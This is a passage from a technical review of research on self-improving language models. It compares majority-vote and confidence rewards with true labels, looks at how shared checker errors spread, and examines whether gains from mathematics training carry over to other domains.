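Wilson and colleagues measured these alignments for Qwen3-4B-Base. For true labels, ρ was about 0.022 on problems where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the wrong votes, ρ was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward, so they were close to the unrelated case.

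A wrong vote also has little influence on its own problem. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 analysable problems with wrong votes. The batch update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them, because the other problems outweighed the wrong vote. The same effect could explain how He and colleagues' model improved on new problems after training on wrong answers, although a batch in which nearly every vote is wrong is a much harder case.

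### Comparing the updates

To compare whole updates, Wilson and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. A direct comparison would be misleading because even two updates from true labels differ when they come from different problems. They therefore divided the problems into two halves and corrected for this variation:

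corrected cosine = X / √(Y × Z)

X is the cosine between a majority-vote update on one half and a true-label update on the other. Y is the cosine between two true-label updates, and Z is the cosine between two majority-vote updates. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, X was 0.360, Y was 0.371 and Z was 0.352, so the corrected cosine was about 1.00. X was low, but even the two true-label updates were only slightly more similar to each other.

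Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the corrected cosine ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. On average, majority votes and true labels pushed these models in the same direction.

The comparison left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because true labels give no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 problems. A majority vote can still give an update on a problem the model never solves, but that update can only reinforce a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues put the excluded problems back, the corrected cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985. But within that one batch, the part of the vote update that pointed away from the true update grew from 43% to 75% of the true update's length, so these problems add a lot of noise even if they add no consistent direction.

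Next, they corrupted true labels in two ways, using the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base each time. In one version, they flipped labels at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share by marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Share of labels flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
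| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The random flips in the first column shorten the expected update but don't change its direction. If 30% of labels flip at random, a right solution earns an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, so the difference is 0.4 instead of 1. Flipping labels by length wrongly teaches the model on every problem that short solutions are better. With 30% of labels flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

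Majority votes also differ from confidence-based rewards in this respect, because a vote's errors vary from problem to problem while a confidence reward favours confident solutions on every problem. On the same solutions, a reward based on self-certainty had a corrected cosine of 0.90.

The experiment clarifies a result from Shafayat and colleagues, who took the votes once from the original model and did about as well as with new votes at every step. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps of training, such old labels were nearly as accurate as new ones but produced only 63% of the update that true labels would have, compared with 98% for new votes. The old labels mostly made the update smaller rather than worse in direction, which should slow training more than it harms the result.

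### Where true labels stay ahead

Training with majority votes produced a weaker model than training with true labels, even though the updates were similar. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems, one with majority votes and the other with true labels, using 256 problems per update. Over 20 updates, single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 rose by about 24 points with majority votes and 26 with true labels. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% for the model trained with majority votes and to 84.5% for the one trained with true labels.

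Majority-vote training therefore brought most of the gain in single attempts and about a quarter of the gain in the model's most common answers. This is close to what sharpening predicts, but not identical. Of 66 hard test problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong, 13 (20%) had a correct most common answer after training, compared with 7% between two sets of samples from the trained model. The training did not include these problems, so none of the improvements came from voting on them.

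Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap with true labels, so noise within each update can't be the main cause. Some of the gap may come from errors that accumulate across updates. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at nine consecutive steps and found an average cosine of 0.03, against 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true-label updates. The errors therefore added up slightly faster than unrelated ones would. The effect was small over nine steps, but its size over hundreds is unknown.

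Another reason for caution is that only Qwen3-4B-Base went through the full training, and Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The same caution applies to He and colleagues' run on wrong answers.

### One update and a long run

The two accounts appear to disagree because "the number of problems" means something different in each. Wilson and colleagues vary the batch, the problems that contribute to one update, and say that having many of them makes errors cancel. Ding varies the whole training set, which determines how often each problem is repeated, and says that having many problems makes collapse more likely.

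A larger batch helps only a little in Ding's theory. Averaging over 16 times as many problems makes the initial imbalance δ about four times smaller, but the common push grows exponentially and soon makes up for that reduction. In the simulations, increasing the batch from 8 problems to 128 raised the threshold only from 355 problems to 765.

The accounts also cover different stretches of training. Wilson and colleagues compare updates at a given moment and find that the errors have almost no common direction. Ding's model starts in this state, where the pushes cancel, but a small imbalance can then grow. Training can therefore collapse at step 500 even if the update at step 20 was good. Wilson and colleagues saw no clear growth in the alignment of errors within a batch by step 20, but their runs were short. A better test would track this alignment in a language model until it collapses.

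Findings on repetition also seem to conflict. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model revisits the same problems until their errors accumulate, yet He and colleagues' model was safest when it revisited 32 problems hundreds of times. This may be because the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. With group-relative advantages, a problem with unanimous answers produces no update, so any error in the answer becomes permanent but causes no further changes to the rest of the model.

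In both accounts, the danger is that the model makes the same error on many problems. Adding unlabelled problems can help, contrary to the simplest form of the sharpening view, because correct votes on some problems outweigh wrong votes on others. But the climbing view's prediction that more problems give better results may not hold, since a larger set also gives a common error more time to spread. Ding suggests training in small portions, or starting with problems on which the model is already confident, but has not tested either. Mixing subjects might make errors less alike, depending on what the subjects have in common.

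### The same number of errors, shared or separate

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) directly tested the difference between shared and separate errors. They trained a small Transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the exact probability of each one instead of estimating it from samples.

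The reward came from a deliberately flawed checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. In one version, the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in another it was the same for all 64. The checker made the same number of mistakes in both versions, so they could not be distinguished by counting its errors.

Before training with this reward, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. When each problem had a different wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5% and the model reached 97% accuracy. When every problem had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training and accuracy reached only 84%. Results in this second case varied widely between runs, and the share fell in some of them. With updates three times as large, the share rose in all ten runs with the same wrong answer, by an average of 60 percentage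 points, while wrong answers that differed between problems still became rarer.

This difference arises because the problems share parameters. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on the others too, and when the checker rejects it, training makes it less likely. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 counteracts the increase, which doesn't happen if the checker accepts it on every problem. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference.

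They also compared two ways to repair a checker that had both kinds of flaw. One repair stopped it from accepting the shared wrong answer, and the other stopped it from accepting any of the separate ones. Each removed 64 mistakes. With the smaller updates, the model reached 98.7% accuracy after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, a gap of 7.8 points. With the larger updates, the gap was 38 points. A gap of about 6 points appeared even without shared parameters, so sharing accounted for most of the 38-point gap but little of the 7.8-point one.

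The protection against separate errors failed when the updates were made still larger, and the network learned even the wrong answers that the checker accepted on only a few problems. The setting was also artificial, since Li and colleagues had planted the wrong answers in the model. In a language model, a shared error would more likely be a faulty method or a common misconception than one identical answer, and it would be harder to recognise.

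The flaws in this checker also stayed fixed during training, whereas in a closed loop they can change with the model. A majority vote accepts a wrong answer when the model gives that answer most often. Once a faulty method starts to spread, the vote will therefore accept its answers on more and more problems, leaving fewer on which training discourages the method.

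## Whether gains in one domain carry over to others

A model uses the same parameters for mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation, so training on one of them affects the rest. Training might strengthen a generally useful habit, such as checking a result against the question, but it might also teach the model to reason at length when the user asked for a one-word answer. Experiments on self-review seldom test tasks very different from the training problems, so most of the evidence on carryover comes from training on mathematics with known answers.

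### Four distances

| What the researchers test | Example, after training on small logic puzzles | Sign of overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | Unseen puzzles with two or three people | Scores rise only on the training puzzles |
| Harder problems of the same kind | Puzzles with eight people | Scores rise only at the sizes used in training |
| Another reasoning domain | Programming or planning | Scores fall below their starting level |
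| Tasks that need little reasoning | Answering a question about a short passage | Scores fall below their starting level |

Nobody expects practice at logic puzzles to improve reading comprehension. If a model's programming scores stay the same after training in another domain, the model has learned something narrow but lost nothing, whereas if they fall, training has damaged or suppressed an ability it had.

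Qi and colleagues' self-review loop improved results on new puzzles, both of the sizes used in training and larger. But training on open-ended problems barely changed scores on logic puzzles.

### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason. They compared the models with a measure called the Transferability Index:

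relative gain on a test = (score after training − score before) / score before

Transferability Index = 100 × average relative gain outside mathematics / average relative gain in mathematics

They calculated the index for two groups of four tests. One group covers other kinds of reasoning, with questions on science, programming, planning and medicine. The tests in the other group need little reasoning and involve answering questions about a passage, judging how long events usually take, following formatting instructions, and spotting invented facts. If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its scores in another group rise by 10%, its index for that group is 20. A negative index means the group's scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

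By this measure, reinforcement learning preserved general ability better than supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine fine-tuned models had a negative index, while five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. But a very low starting score can inflate a relative gain, and the index changes with the size of the gain in mathematics even if nothing else differs. The next table compares the reported index with the plain average score on those four tests.

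| Model | Training | Average before → after | Reported index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL | Reinforcement learning | 17.7% → 17.7% | 104.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-SimpleRL | Reinforcement learning | 24.7% → 24.7% | 76.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning | 54.8% → 40.4% | −6.8 |
| LIMO-32B | Fine-tuning | 60.3% → 57.0% | −6.7 |

The 1.5B model has an index above 100 because its score on questions about a passage rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, a relative gain of more than 300%, and its score for spotting invented facts rose from 1.1% to 2.1%. Its other two scores fell. The two 32B models have almost the same index, although one lost 14 points and the other 3. DAPO-Qwen-32B's losses look small because the index divides them by its gain in mathematics, where its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 3.7% to 34.7%.

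The models also had different starting points. All six reinforcement learning models began as base models, without instruction training. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as instruction-trained versions, whose scores could drop further because they started higher. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.2% on spotting invented facts as a base model and 64.6% after instruction training. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model.

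### One base model, trained in different ways

To remove this difference, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning (GRPO), rewarding correct final answers. They trained two others to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only its solutions with correct answers. One of these copies learned from solutions in which the larger model reasoned at length before answering, and the other learned from more direct solutions.

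| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |
| Imitating long deliberation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitating direct solutions | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |

These averages come from the individual test scores. The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0%.

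Most of the improvement in reasoning outside mathematics came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7% and all three trained models scored between 65% and 69%. On the remaining tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average score from 36.6% to 46.2%, while either kind of imitation left it within a point of 36.6%.

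The planning test, ACPBench, has an even larger effect on the index. Calculated from the scores, the index for other reasoning is 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for imitating long deliberation. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15 and about 0, respectively. The model that imitated direct solutions has the highest index, 742, mainly because it gained so little in mathematics. For the same reason, its index on the tests that need little reasoning is −250, although it lost only 17 points. The model that imitated long deliberation lost 25 points on those tests, but its index is −41.

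Huan and colleagues argue that gains from reinforcement learning transfer better because it changes the model less. They measured how far each trained model's next-token probabilities had moved from the base model's. On an instruction-following test, the distance was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitating direct solutions. However, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for imitation, and that may explain part of the difference.

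For self-review, the important difference may be who wrote the training text. In reinforcement learning, as in most forms of self-review, the model trains on its own solutions, whereas the imitating models trained on another model's. The experiment shows that training a model on its own mathematics solutions can help in other domains when a program marks the answers accurately, but it doesn't show that the same happens when the model does the marking. Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes and true labels push a model in nearly the same direction, which makes similar transfer plausible early in training, but they tested only mathematics.

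### The same problems, a different model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, on almost the same mathematics problems. They tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. After reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight of the 14, one model improved while the other got worse.

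| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: reinforcement | Qwen: imitation | Gemma: before | Gemma: reinforcement | Gemma: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 14.3% | 33.1% | 63.0% | 25.9% | 28.4% | 31.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 18.8% | 30.5% | 30.8% | 8.9% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 56.1% | 38.1% | 35.9% | 32.8% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 65.0% | 49.6% |
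| Tool use | 30.9% | 22.7% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 9.3% |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 22.0% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 23.9% |

Gemma gained only a few points in mathematics, so it may have had little improvement to carry over. Imitation did much more damage, lowering Qwen's scores on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma's on all 14. But it also raised Qwen's AIME score far more than reinforcement learning did and gave the best result on science.

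The measurements also vary widely between studies. Before training, the same Qwen model scored 54.3% on ACPBench here and 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' evaluation. Reinforcement learning's Transferability Index drops from 84 to about 20 when we calculate it from Cheng and colleagues' scores, using the same four tests of other reasoning and their own mathematics tests. On MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, imitating long deliberation lowered Qwen's score from 67.7% to 38.2% in Huan and colleagues' experiment but raised it from 50.0% to 66.7% in Cheng and colleagues'.

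Cheng and colleagues used the first 200 updates of Qwen's reinforcement learning to predict its scores as they extended training to 350 updates. The predictions were close for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning. A steady rise in scores in the training domain is therefore a poor guide to performance in other domains.

### Lost ability or unreadable answers

A test score can change because a model reasons differently or because it writes its answer differently. The two are easy to tell apart in Huan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B, the instruction-trained version of their base model. This model can deliberate before answering or answer directly, depending on the prompt. Without deliberation, it scored 70.7% on HaluEval, which tests spotting invented facts, and 90.5% on IFEval, which tests following instructions. With deliberation, it scored 5.5% and 42.9%. The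 parameters were the same both times, so the model can't have lost the ability to do either task.

Models trained by imitation may still have much of the ability they appear to have lost. HaluEval questions take a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50%, yet the two imitating models in Huan and colleagues' experiment scored 2.3% and 3.3%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the marking program found no usable answer. In another example, a user asked for a resignation email and told the model to begin by repeating the request. The model trained on long deliberation instead began by discussing what the user wanted, repeated the same points for more than 3,000 tokens, and never wrote the email. The user gets nothing useful whether or not the ability is lost, but a model that still has it may need only a different prompt or some practice in answering briefly.

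Two of Cheng and colleagues' tests, one of medical questions and one of common sense about time, compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. The model doesn't have to write anything, so a failure to write a readable answer can't explain a lower score. Imitation did not lower Qwen's scores on either test, but Gemma's fell from 39.2% to 34.3% on the medical questions and from 76.5% to 67.4% on common sense about time.

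Changes in answer format can also look like gains in ability. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen's score on questions about a passage rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. The test measures overlap with a reference answer, so a model that learns to answer briefly and stop can score much higher without reading any better. Similarly, the base model scored 54.3% on the planning test in one evaluation and 10.7% in the other, so most of the rise from 10.7% probably has little to do with planning.

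Individual answers show both kinds of loss. In one task, the model had to request facts about axolotls through a software tool. The original Qwen model wrote a single correct request. The trained model wrote the same request but then invented further exchanges with the tool and repeated the request, so its answer was marked wrong. In a HaluEval question, the trained model answered in the right format but accepted a false claim about which of two magazines was older, although the passage gave the dates of the older one. The original model had rejected the claim.

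### Which strategies survive training

Cheng and colleagues try to explain these mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning favours the strategies that work on the most training problems, giving more weight to problems that resemble the new one. With a very weak drift penalty and enough training, only the most favoured strategies survive:

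chance of a surviving strategy after training = its chance before / total chance before of all surviving strategies

Suppose a model facing a new kind of task chooses strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. If the model stops using C, A's chance rises to 40% and B's to 60%. The model then succeeds twice as often if only A solves the new task, but it can no longer succeed if only C does.

Imitation narrows the choice of strategies further because it favours only those the teacher used. If the teacher always used B, the model would lose A too, even if A worked equally well on the training problems. This would explain why imitation does more damage, and why imitating another Qwen model harmed Gemma more than Qwen.

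The theory accounts for both gains and losses, but it doesn't yet predict which will occur. That would require measuring how similar the training problems are to each new task in the ways that affect the model's performance, and Cheng and colleagues instead infer that similarity from the results. In a closed loop, the strategies that survive would presumably be those the reviewer approves most often, whether or not they work.

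Some direct evidence suggests that strategies become less varied after reinforcement learning. For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort 32 solutions by strategy, 16 from Qwen before reinforcement learning and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy not found in the 16 earlier solutions, though it may have been rare rather than new.

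Training that favours rare strategies can help a model solve problems it could not solve before, even in another domain. Cheng and colleagues tested this on BoxNet, a set of Reasoning Gym planning puzzles in which the model moves coloured boxes to their targets. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. On one puzzle, none of Gemma's 1,024 plans were correct before training, and 749 were correct afterwards. These results are stronger evidence that training can make new problems solvable than Qi and colleagues' flat pass@32 scores are against it, but Cheng and colleagues' training relied on known correct answers.

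### Training on the model's own votes and confidence

There is much less evidence from closed loops. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models with a majority-vote reward on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, without giving them the answers. They then tested the models on the same problems, two other sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond.

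| | AIME 2026 (training problems) | HMMT 2026 | MinervaMath | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before | 30.0% | 9.7% | 25.2% | 38.8% |
| 1.7B, after | 30.7% | 7.3% | 25.5% | 38.6% |
| 4B, before | 55.3% | 11.5% | 31.0% | 56.6% |
| 4B, after | 60.0% | 10.9% | 30.6% | 56.9% |

The smaller model got only one more right answer out of 150 on the training problems, so there was almost no gain to carry over. The larger model improved on the 30 training problems but stayed about the same elsewhere, with almost no loss. This looks like mild overfitting to the training problems.

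Training the smaller model on S1K, a more varied collection of 1,000 problems, worked better. The model's average score on the same four tests rose from 25.9% to 28.6%, and its score on the science questions rose by about two points. The training didn't include any of the four tests, so this is some evidence that majority-vote training can help on new problems.

Gwak and Ritter also tried adding a small bonus to the majority-vote reward, to distinguish between solutions that reach the same answer. One version favoured solutions in which the model was more confident, and the other favoured solutions in which its uncertainty varied a lot overall but changed smoothly from one part to the next. With the 30 AIME problems, each bonus raised the smaller model's average on the four tests by about two points compared with plain majority voting. In a separate analysis, the estimated advantage of the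 uncertainty-based bonus was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 2.85, so it may have had no real benefit.

The bonus was at most 0.05, while agreeing with the majority instead of disagreeing raised the reward by 2, but the bonus can still have a large effect. When all the solutions to a problem agree, the bonus makes their rewards differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages. Training therefore continues on problems where it would otherwise have stopped. Even a random bonus has this effect, so a fair test has to compare any proposed bonus with a random one. The smaller model averaged 25.5% with plain voting, 26.0% with the random bonus, and 27.6% with the uncertainty bonus.

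Intuitor, a method cited by Gwak and Ritter, rewards a model only for self-certainty, a measure of its confidence. Training on mathematics with this reward reportedly improved performance on other kinds of tasks. Better formatting may explain part of such gains, as it did with other confidence rewards.

### Whether the skill of reviewing carries over

A model that became a better reviewer in general could use that skill in domains where it had not trained. Gwak and Ritter tested this with CriticBench, which asks a model to judge whether solutions are right. The smaller model judged 67.8% correctly before training, 66.8% after majority-vote training on the AIME problems, and 68.0% with either the uncertainty bonus or the random bonus. This is a weak test because the model's problem-solving had improved very little, but the results give no sign that practice in solving problems made it a better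 reviewer.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models directly on a related skill, predicting their own behaviour. The questions included how likely the model was to answer a problem correctly, how often its answers would contain a certain feature, and whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. The researchers then ran the model to find the true answers. In one example, adding a misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models predicted that their answers would stay the same.

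Raw accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured improvement over a rule that uses only how often each outcome occurs overall.

Reinforcement learning on a mixture of these questions improved all three models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on one type of question at a time often improved its performance on other types, but unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably. The fine-tuned model failed on types of question outside its training, and subsequent reinforcement learning did not fix this. In another experiment, the models learned to predict how a change would affect the rest of a long conversation. This raised the average score on the original questions for two models but lowered it for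 the third, Qwen3-8B.

Learning the answer format may account for some of the transfer here as well. A correct prediction earned a reward of 1, and an answer in the required format earned a further 0.5 whether or not the prediction was right. A model that learned only to use this format could therefore improve on types of question it had never practised. Training another copy on the format reward alone would show how large this effect is.

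Zeng and colleagues also tested whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. In one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did. Only one pair of models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed an advantage for self-prediction. The models seem to have learned mostly how language models in general respond to prompts, with little sign of special access to their own workings. If reviewing works the same way, a model would have no advantage in judging its own reasoning, and a more capable model could often judge it better.

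## Whether training on varied domains prevents specialisation

A model that reviews its work on many kinds of problem might develop more general habits than one that practises on a single kind, which might learn shortcuts that work only on that kind. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on a single domain and another on several, using the same number of problems for each, and comparing them on domains that neither had practised. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this test in *On-Policy Self-Training*, where they ran a closed loop on one, two and three domains.

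### A model that writes its own exercises

The model starts with only the names of topics, such as "college mathematics" or "rate, time, and distance word problems".

1. The model writes a question on the topic, with a worked solution and an answer.
2. It solves the question again without seeing its solution, then rewords the question and solves that version too. The question drops out unless both attempts give the original answer.
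3. A student copy of the model attempts the question several times. If every attempt gives the original answer, the question is too easy and also drops out.
4. The student writes a new solution, seeing only the question. A teacher copy also sees the model's worked solution. As in Wu and Raghunathan's method, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. After each update, the teacher's parameters move 5% of the way towards the student's. The process repeats with new questions, for seven rounds in the main setting.

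This teacher receives a solution that the model wrote itself, while Wu and Raghunathan's received a reference solution. The check in step 2 measures consistency, so it doesn't catch an error that the model makes every time, as Sick and colleagues acknowledge.

In one test, Sick and colleagues switched off both filters and replaced three-quarters of the answers with wrong ones. The model still improved from 37.5% to 40.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. It scored almost the same, 40.6%, when the teacher saw no worked solution, so the wrong answers seem to have had little effect either way. A copy of the model that only imitated the wrong answers fell to 33.1%.

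### Mixing two or three domains

Sick and colleagues took their training topics from MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday event. The table gives scores for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. None of the training topics came from the last four tests in the table.

| Topics used in training | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GPQA | ARC | MATH500 | Winogrande |
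|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 48.7% | 72.7% | 28.8% | 39.1% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| One domain, with a separate model for each | 47.7% | 56.2% | 80.9% | – | – | – | – |
| MMLU and HellaSwag | 46.9% | 55.6% | 74.3% | 30.3% | 44.9% | 48.0% | 51.8% |
| HellaSwag and GSM8K | 42.6% | 54.6% | 77.0% | 31.3% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| MMLU and GSM8K | 48.8% | 50.8% | 78.5% | 28.8% | 44.5% | 64.1% | 52.7% |
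| All three | 48.4% | 55.4% | 77.9% | 29.3% | 45.3% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

The mixture of MMLU and GSM8K gained most on the last four tests, by an average of 3.9 points, while the other mixtures gained between 0.2 and 1.9. As with the Transferability Index, one test, here MATH500, accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the average gains range only from 2.6 to 3.0 points. The best mixture therefore stands out only in competition mathematics, which is close to the GSM8K word problems used in training.

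Training on a mixture of MMLU and HellaSwag lowered the MATH500 score by 8.5 points. This mixture had no word problems from GSM8K, though MMLU's topics include college mathematics. A lack of mathematics can't fully explain the drop, because the mixture of all three domains included GSM8K and still lowered the score by 4.9 points. All three models trained on mixtures with HellaSwag scored lower on MATH500 than the untrained model, while the only one trained on a mixture without it scored higher. HellaSwag's practice in choosing a likely ending may interfere with long calculations, but one run of each mixture isn't enough to establish this.

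Some of these changes could be due to chance. With 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 points for a score near 50% and about 3 points for the difference between two such scores. The loss of 8.5 points and the gain of 7.6 are probably real, the loss of 4.9 is doubtful, and the loss of 0.7 is too small to distinguish from chance. Scores would also vary if the training were repeated. Sick and colleagues trained the single-domain models with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 1.2 points, but they report no repeats for the mixtures.

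Two of the other tests provide little evidence about transfer. On Winogrande's two-choice questions, the model did no better than guessing before training and barely better afterwards. GPQA has only 198 four-choice questions, too few for a change of one or two points to be meaningful. The gains of 4 to 6 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, are better evidence.

The model answered all the tests except GSM8K and MATH500 without reasoning first. When it could reason, it scored 69.9% on MMLU before self-training, and self-training with reasoning added only 1.2 points, compared with 10.2 without it. Much of the 10.2-point gain may therefore have come from learning to give immediately the answers it could already reach by reasoning. That is useful, but it fits the sharpening view better than the idea that the model learned a new general habit.

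The results also don't show that training on more domains is better. On the four tests not tied to a particular topic, training on all three domains gave an average score of 44.4%, while training on two gave 45.6%, averaged across the three possible pairs. Sick and colleagues don't report scores on these tests for the single-domain models, so the central comparison between narrow and broad training is missing.

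The model trained on all three domains averaged one point less on them than the separate models. On GSM8K it scored 3 points less, losing more than a third of the gain from training on that domain alone. Interference between domains could explain this loss, but so could less practice at word problems, which can't be ruled out because Sick and colleagues don't state how many questions each mixture contained.

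### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, held the amount of training constant and used an artificial task in which the model's strategy is easy to see. The model receives an output and a short program that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find several inputs that produce that output. A computer runs the program on each proposed input to decide the reward, so the training uses an external check.

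One program replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next, pairing the last digit with the first. If the output is 22, the two input digits must differ by 2. The model can choose the first digit and calculate the second, which gives 20, 31, 42 and so on. Pang and Wang call this strategy derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and test each one, which becomes impractical for longer strings because there are already 100 million strings of eight digits.

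Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received the same number of training updates. The narrow copy was trained only on programs for which several inputs can give the same output. For the mixed copy, half the tasks used programs with exactly one correct input, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit.

Both copies solved about 91% of tasks with new programs of the first kind. They differed on harder tasks, especially those in which the output was longer or shorter than the input. Over three training runs, the narrow copy averaged 5.3% on these tasks and the mixed copy 21.7%. The narrow copy used derivation in 48% of its responses and the mixed copy in 93%. The narrow copy had learned the better strategy, since it used derivation in 85% of its responses to familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar ones it often went back to guessing. Most of its failures were long runs of guesses that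 reached the length limit.

### Reading the solutions

To count strategies, Pang and Wang had another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, label each written solution by whether it calculated most of the digits from equations or guessed them and tested the result. The model labelled both right and wrong solutions, so the counts don't depend on whether the solutions were correct. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 96 of 100 solutions, which is accurate enough for a difference as large as the one between 48% and 93%. Each solution received only one label, even if it mixed both strategies.

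They also used a simple classifier to predict the strategy from the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The classifier did better than chance at the start of the narrow copy's response, but with the mixed copy it did so only after the response had gone through the program. Pang and Wang suggest that the narrow copy may choose a strategy before it analyses the problem. However, the model processes the program in the prompt before it starts writing, so an early choice could still depend on the problem.

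Finally, they tested both copies on ordinary mathematics and read solutions to problems where the copies disagreed. One problem was to find every base b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97, meaning that b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The mixed copy rewrote 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 had to divide 56. It checked all the divisors of 56 and found both bases, 21 and 49. The narrow copy rearranged the condition differently, considered only the divisors of 7, and missed 21. In another problem, dividing x⁶ − 3 by x + 1, the narrow copy completed all six steps of the long division, while the mixed copy did not keep track of the steps.

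Pang and Wang conclude from such cases that the mixed copy was better at keeping track of a problem's structure and the narrow copy was better at long mechanical work, though the scores only weakly support this.

| Test | Before training | Narrow | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| Minerva | 36.0% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
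| AMC 2023 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6% | 38.1% | 39.9% |

The mixed copy's average is about 4 points higher than the narrow copy's. The two AIME tests and the AMC account for 3.5 of those points. The mixed copy solved 32 of their 100 problems and the narrow copy solved 25. On MATH500, the narrow copy solved seven more of the 500 problems than the mixed copy. Each model answered each problem once, so differences of this size could easily disappear if the tests were repeated. The results on the digit strings are much stronger evidence that the choice of training tasks can change a model's strategy.

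### Why the added tasks helped

Pang and Wang explain the effect by how much information a model needs to find a correct answer:

bits needed = log₂(number of possible answers / number of correct answers)

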